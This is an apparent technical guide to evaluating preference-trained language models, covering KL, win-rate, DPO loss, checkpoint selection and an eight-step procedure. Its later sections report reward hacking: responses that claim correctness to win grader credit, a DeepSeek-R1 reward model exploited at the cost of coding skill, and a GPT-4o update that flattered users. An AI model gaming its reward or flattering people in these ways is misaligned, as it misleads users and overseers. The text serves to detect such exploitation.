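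Tests on stored responses may not reveal such a bias in advance. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, describes attempts to prevent it by varying the length of the reward model's training examples, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began, so the developers tracked response length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the language model started writing longer responses without improving them.

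Answers can also grow longer because of the loss rather than the reward model. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which answers were often correct and the reward was rising, but the answers kept getting longer for no benefit. The loss added up tokens in a way that favoured longer responses, and averaging within each response first removed that incentive. Comparing the rewards of short and long answers of equal quality can help identify this problem. If the long ones score no higher and length is still growing, the loss is worth checking.

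### KL and quality move separately

A high KL with no change in average quality can come from a harmless change in style. The exact KL at each token shows where the two models differ. If the change is a new opening phrase, most of the KL will be in the first few tokens. Large gains on some prompts can also cancel large losses on others, which sampling several responses per prompt would reveal.

Training may also have continued past the peak in mean gold reward. In the example, mean gold reward is back at its starting value at 0.59 nats, so a developer who tested only that model would conclude that training had done nothing. Only scoring earlier checkpoints would show that the reward had risen and then fallen.

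The opposite case, in which KL is low but a rare behaviour has got worse, is harder to detect, because a thousandfold increase in harmful answers can add less than 0.01 nats. Random prompts are inefficient for finding such behaviour. It takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand, and three million for one that occurs once in a million. Developers can instead use prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and run both models on them equally often so that they don't blame training for a fault that was already there. They can also compute the log-ratios of known bad responses. A log-ratio of 6.9 means that a response has become a thousand times as likely, but this method covers only the wordings that someone has collected.

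### Mean reward and win-rate move apart

When win-rate and mean reward disagree, the usual reason is that a few large gains or losses dominate the mean. A histogram of the per-prompt reward differences will show them, and reading the responses at both ends shows whether the large differences are real or errors in the reward model.

The measurements can also disagree because the scores describe the judge's preferences poorly. Zhang and Ranganath point out that under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 77.8% of the time. A developer can check a few such triples. If A beats C only half the time, differences in reward don't translate into preferences, and mean reward is no longer a form of win-rate.

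### Why a lower DPO loss need not raise win-rate

Zhang and Ranganath show why choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs can be a mistake. Part of the problem is that the loss ignores responses that aren't in the stored pairs. But the problem remains even if every pair contains a new response from the model being trained and one from the starting model.

In one of their examples, a prompt has three possible responses. Judges prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time, and Bradley-Terry holds exactly. With β = 1:

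| | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win-rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

Model 2 has the higher win-rate and the lower KL, but model 1 has the lower loss. The DPO loss measures how well a model's log-ratios predict the judges' choices. Model 2's log-ratios imply that judges would prefer the middle response to the worst one 97% of the time, but they would do so only 60% of the time, and the loss penalises this overconfidence heavily. Model 1's log-ratios imply 15%, which wrongly predicts that judges would usually prefer the worst response, but this error adds less to the loss. Users, however, benefit from model 2 almost never giving the worst response.

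DPO and RLHF can share an optimum, where the log-ratios predict the choices correctly. But before training reaches that optimum, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhang and Ranganath think this explains why it often helps to stop DPO after a single pass, long before any sign of overfitting. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win-rate.

RLHF differs in that its objective is itself a form of win-rate plus a penalty. Across their reinforcement learning runs, a lower training loss went with a higher test win-rate (p = 0.00008), but the choice of β was not significantly related to win-rate. They suggest running several random seeds because some runs optimise much better than others. In these experiments, however, the same judge labelled the training data and decided the win-rates. If the reward model has an error like the one on D, the best-optimised run can produce the worst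 model.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The win-rate used for selection should come from an independent judge, since the proxy win-rate would pick β = 0.5 in the example.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates that score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each gets 500 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 3.4 points better than it is, on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this inflation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, picked settings and checkpoints by mean reward on a validation set and reported the mean on a test set. Using new prompts doesn't correct a biased reward model, however.

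Developers need not choose a model on preference scores alone. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 developers released a checkpoint that did better in mathematics, code and reasoning, even though other checkpoints scored higher on chat benchmarks judged by language models.

### An evaluation procedure

The following steps would catch most of these problems.

1. Choose the prompts before training, with separate sets for selection and final results, and include the kinds of prompt used in training. Sample responses at the settings users will get. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) both use a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. The DeepSeek team avoided temperature 0 because it made long answers repetitive and gave erratic results between checkpoints. KL needs its own samples, at temperature 1 without top-p.

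2. Keep the starting model, and save several checkpoints from each of several seeds.

3. Measure each checkpoint's win-rate against the starting model under the training reward model and under at least one independent judge. Show each judge both orders, and report intervals clustered by prompt, the share of ties and the average lengths.

4. Plot both win-rates against KL. The point at which the curves separate is more informative than either final value.

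5. Add best-of-n from the starting model to the same plot, using the same reward model. In the example, best-of-4 and the β = 1 model have similar proxy win-rates, but best-of-4 has a gold win-rate of 64.1%, against 53.5% for the trained model, so simple selection made better use of the reward model than training did. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair is another useful baseline. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, done perfectly, it has a win-rate of 50% plus twice the variance of the responses' standings. With consistent labels and no ties this is 66.7%, the same as best-of-2.

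6. Have people label a few hundred new pairs from the checkpoint that looks best, and compute the reward model's accuracy on them.

7. Read the responses with the highest rewards. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined a model trained against written grading criteria and found responses that gained credit by claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the judge had to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. At one checkpoint, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

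8. Run capability and safety tests that the reward model doesn't score, on both the starting model and the trained one.

Training has improved the model if the independent win-rate's interval lies above 50%, the gain remains after controlling for length, the reward model still orders most new pairs correctly, and no other test result has worsened by more than its error. Training has exploited the reward model if the proxy win-rate rises from one checkpoint to the next while the independent win-rate falls by more than its error. Reward-model accuracy below 50% on new pairs is strong supporting evidence of exploitation. If the independent win-rate's interval includes 50%, the developer can't draw either conclusion, whatever the proxy win-rate, and needs more comparisons or a better judge. If the gain in preference is real but the model has lost ability, the developer has to decide whether the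 trade-off is worth making.

With 1,000 comparisons and a judge that follows gold reward, the β = 2 model's win-rate would be 54.8%, plus or minus about 3 points, which indicates an improvement. The β = 0.5 model's win-rate would be far below 50%, which clearly indicates exploitation. The β = 1 model is still slightly better than the starting model but worse than the β = 2 model. Its win-rate would be 53.5%, and telling that from 54.8% would take well over 10,000 comparisons for each model. The problem can be detected earlier with the labelled pairs. With 200 pairs from each model and one human label per pair, the reward model's accuracy would be about 58% at β = 2 and 41% at β = 1, each plus or minus 7 points.

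### What recent model reports publish

*Rufus-Air* (2026), the report on an open model trained in eight stages, covers more of this procedure than a single headline score would. The last stage is reinforcement learning against a public reward model. A learned reward is easy to exploit, so the developers put this stage last to limit how long training can exploit it. They publish curves for the training reward, the reward on held-out prompts and response length, along with benchmark results from before and after the stage.

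On Arena-Hard v2, the win-rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The checkpoints from before and after the stage were each compared with an early GPT-4 from March 2023 rather than with each other. If Bradley-Terry held between whole models, the new checkpoint would beat the old one about 62% of the time on hard prompts and 64% on creative writing. The two gains would then be much closer than the increases of 6 and 14 points suggest. Comparing the two checkpoints directly would have shown this without the assumption.

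The held-out reward comes from the same reward model as the training reward, so it can't reveal whether the language model is exploiting that reward model. Each benchmark has only one judge, and the account of this stage includes neither KL divergence nor intervals for the win-rates. The other benchmarks were more useful. When the developers tried prompts from a different dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and they dropped those prompts. In the final run, the monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points.

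Some reports now also include a reading of successful outputs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) follows a model's behaviour on terminal tasks across training checkpoints and audits its passing attempts to see whether they really solve the task. This audit checks for exploitation of automatic tests, but the same method can check for exploitation of preference rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in which such checks caught a problem with a preference reward. To build its helpfulness reward model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times in random order and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. Even so, the reward from this model rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. The team attributed this to reward hacking and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of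 the final stage's 1,700 steps.

With that limit, the final stage raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win-rate from 62.1% to 87.6% and the Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The stage also rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, so these gains can't all be attributed to the preference reward. The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete, because the reward model was trained on questions that don't require reasoning. Programming ability could have declined through forgetting even if the answers to those questions were improving. An independent judge's win-rate on the helpfulness prompts would have distinguished between the two explanations.

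In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with and flatter users to an extreme degree, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in live comparisons. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.
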